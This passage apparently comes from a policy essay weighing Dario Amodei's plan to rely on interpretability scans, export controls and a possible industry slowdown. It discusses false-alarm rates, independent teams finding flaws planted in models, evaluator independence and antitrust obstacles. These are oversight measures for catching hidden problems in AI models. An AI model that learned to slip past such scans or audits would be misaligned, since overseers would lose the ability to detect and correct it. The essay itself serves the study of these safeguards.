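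Companies could make a scan's warning harder to ignore by committing in advance to act on it. For example, a company could promise not to release a flagged model until an independent team has explained why it was flagged. Whether the company would keep that promise depends partly on the false alarm rate. If it tests 20 models a year that have nothing wrong with them and the scan wrongly flags 2%, it will get a false alarm about every two and a half years. If the scan wrongly flags 20%, it will get four a year, and its executives will soon want to abandon the rule.

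### Export controls as a source of time

Training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips. Amodei argues that if democracies stop China from buying the best ones, they can build a lead of one or two years. As they approach powerful AI, they could use part of that lead to put interpretability "on a more solid footing" and still stay ahead. Without controls, he expects the US and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, and neither would risk slowing down.

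Export controls slow the leading country's rival, which makes it less dangerous for the leader to pause AI development. They don't delay powerful AI in the leading country itself, so they give interpretability researchers more time only if the leader does pause.

Amodei's estimate assumes that export controls are effective and well enforced. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

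Pausing would require the leading companies to give up some of their advantage, and a national lead doesn't protect them from each other. If the US is 24 months ahead of China but the top American company is only three months ahead of the next, that company can pause for only three months before it loses first place. The American companies would have to pause together to use more of the national lead.

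Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that this is unlikely, comparing slowing AI companies, even within democracies, to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe". Suppose there is a 30% chance that the companies agree to use half of a 24-month lead for safety, and otherwise they use none of it. Export controls would then provide an average of 3.6 months for safety. That is a weak basis for a plan that needs years, though it might still be worth having, and Amodei supports the controls for other reasons too.

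Competition law adds to the difficulty. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, whereas Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

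Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to object to the kind of promise that would use up a lead, such as an agreement that nobody will train a larger model for six months. The government could remove most of this risk by imposing the limit itself, since companies that separately obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other.

### Anthropic's commercial interests

Anthropic could profit from most of what Amodei proposes. It hopes to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations, and export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Disclosure rules would require relatively little change from it because it already publishes a good deal about its safety work.

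Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's draft bill puts its business interests ahead of its safety concerns and may make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. The draft would also override some state laws, whereas none of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the draft reflects proposals the company had openly advocated since June, and called them "sensible policies".

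Anthropic's commercial motive doesn't make its arguments wrong, and some of its recommendations also come from people who would gain nothing from them. The motive matters more where readers have to rely on Anthropic's own judgment, for instance about how well its tools work or how high the threshold for government action should be. Proposals that could hurt Anthropic's interests, such as letting outsiders measure how often its scans miss planted flaws, deserve more weight.

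Letting companies pay their own evaluators raises a similar concern. Under Anthropic's draft, the payment must not depend on the results, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The July FRONTIER Act would have required a government watchdog to report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the industry.

### The case for slowing AI first

Some people think governments should slow AI development before relying on interpretability. Extra time helps whichever safety method works, including methods nobody has invented yet, whereas money for interpretability is well spent only if interpretability succeeds. Yudkowsky and Soares add that detecting a problem wouldn't tell anyone how to fix it.

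Amodei's plan is also slightly circular. He thinks a slowdown will become possible only if compelling evidence of danger appears, and that interpretability is the most likely source of that evidence. But interpretability may need a slowdown in order to mature. Even a weak scan with partial tools might supply the evidence before then. Visible accidents might too, though people would be relying on the accidents being small.

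The main argument against slowing first is still Amodei's claim that a slowdown may be impossible. A slowdown would also help interpretability less if researchers lost access to the most capable models or the computing power to study them. However, governments can now consider specific ways to slow AI development. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit inputs to development, such as computing power. The center could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They also mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown.

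Anthropic has moved some way towards this view. In October 2026 it said that policymakers may need to target the pace of AI development directly, because automated research could outpace governance and safety work. "Speed itself could become an important risk factor," it wrote. It promised to publish a proposal by 15 January 2027 or explain why it had decided against one.

A slowdown would need a rule for when to end it, and interpretability could help provide one. Governments might, for example, allow faster development once independent teams could find 90% of the flaws planted in the newest models, with few false alarms. Companies would then have a strong commercial reason to pay for interpretability research. They would also have a reason to argue for flaws that are easy to find, so someone outside the companies would have to plant them.
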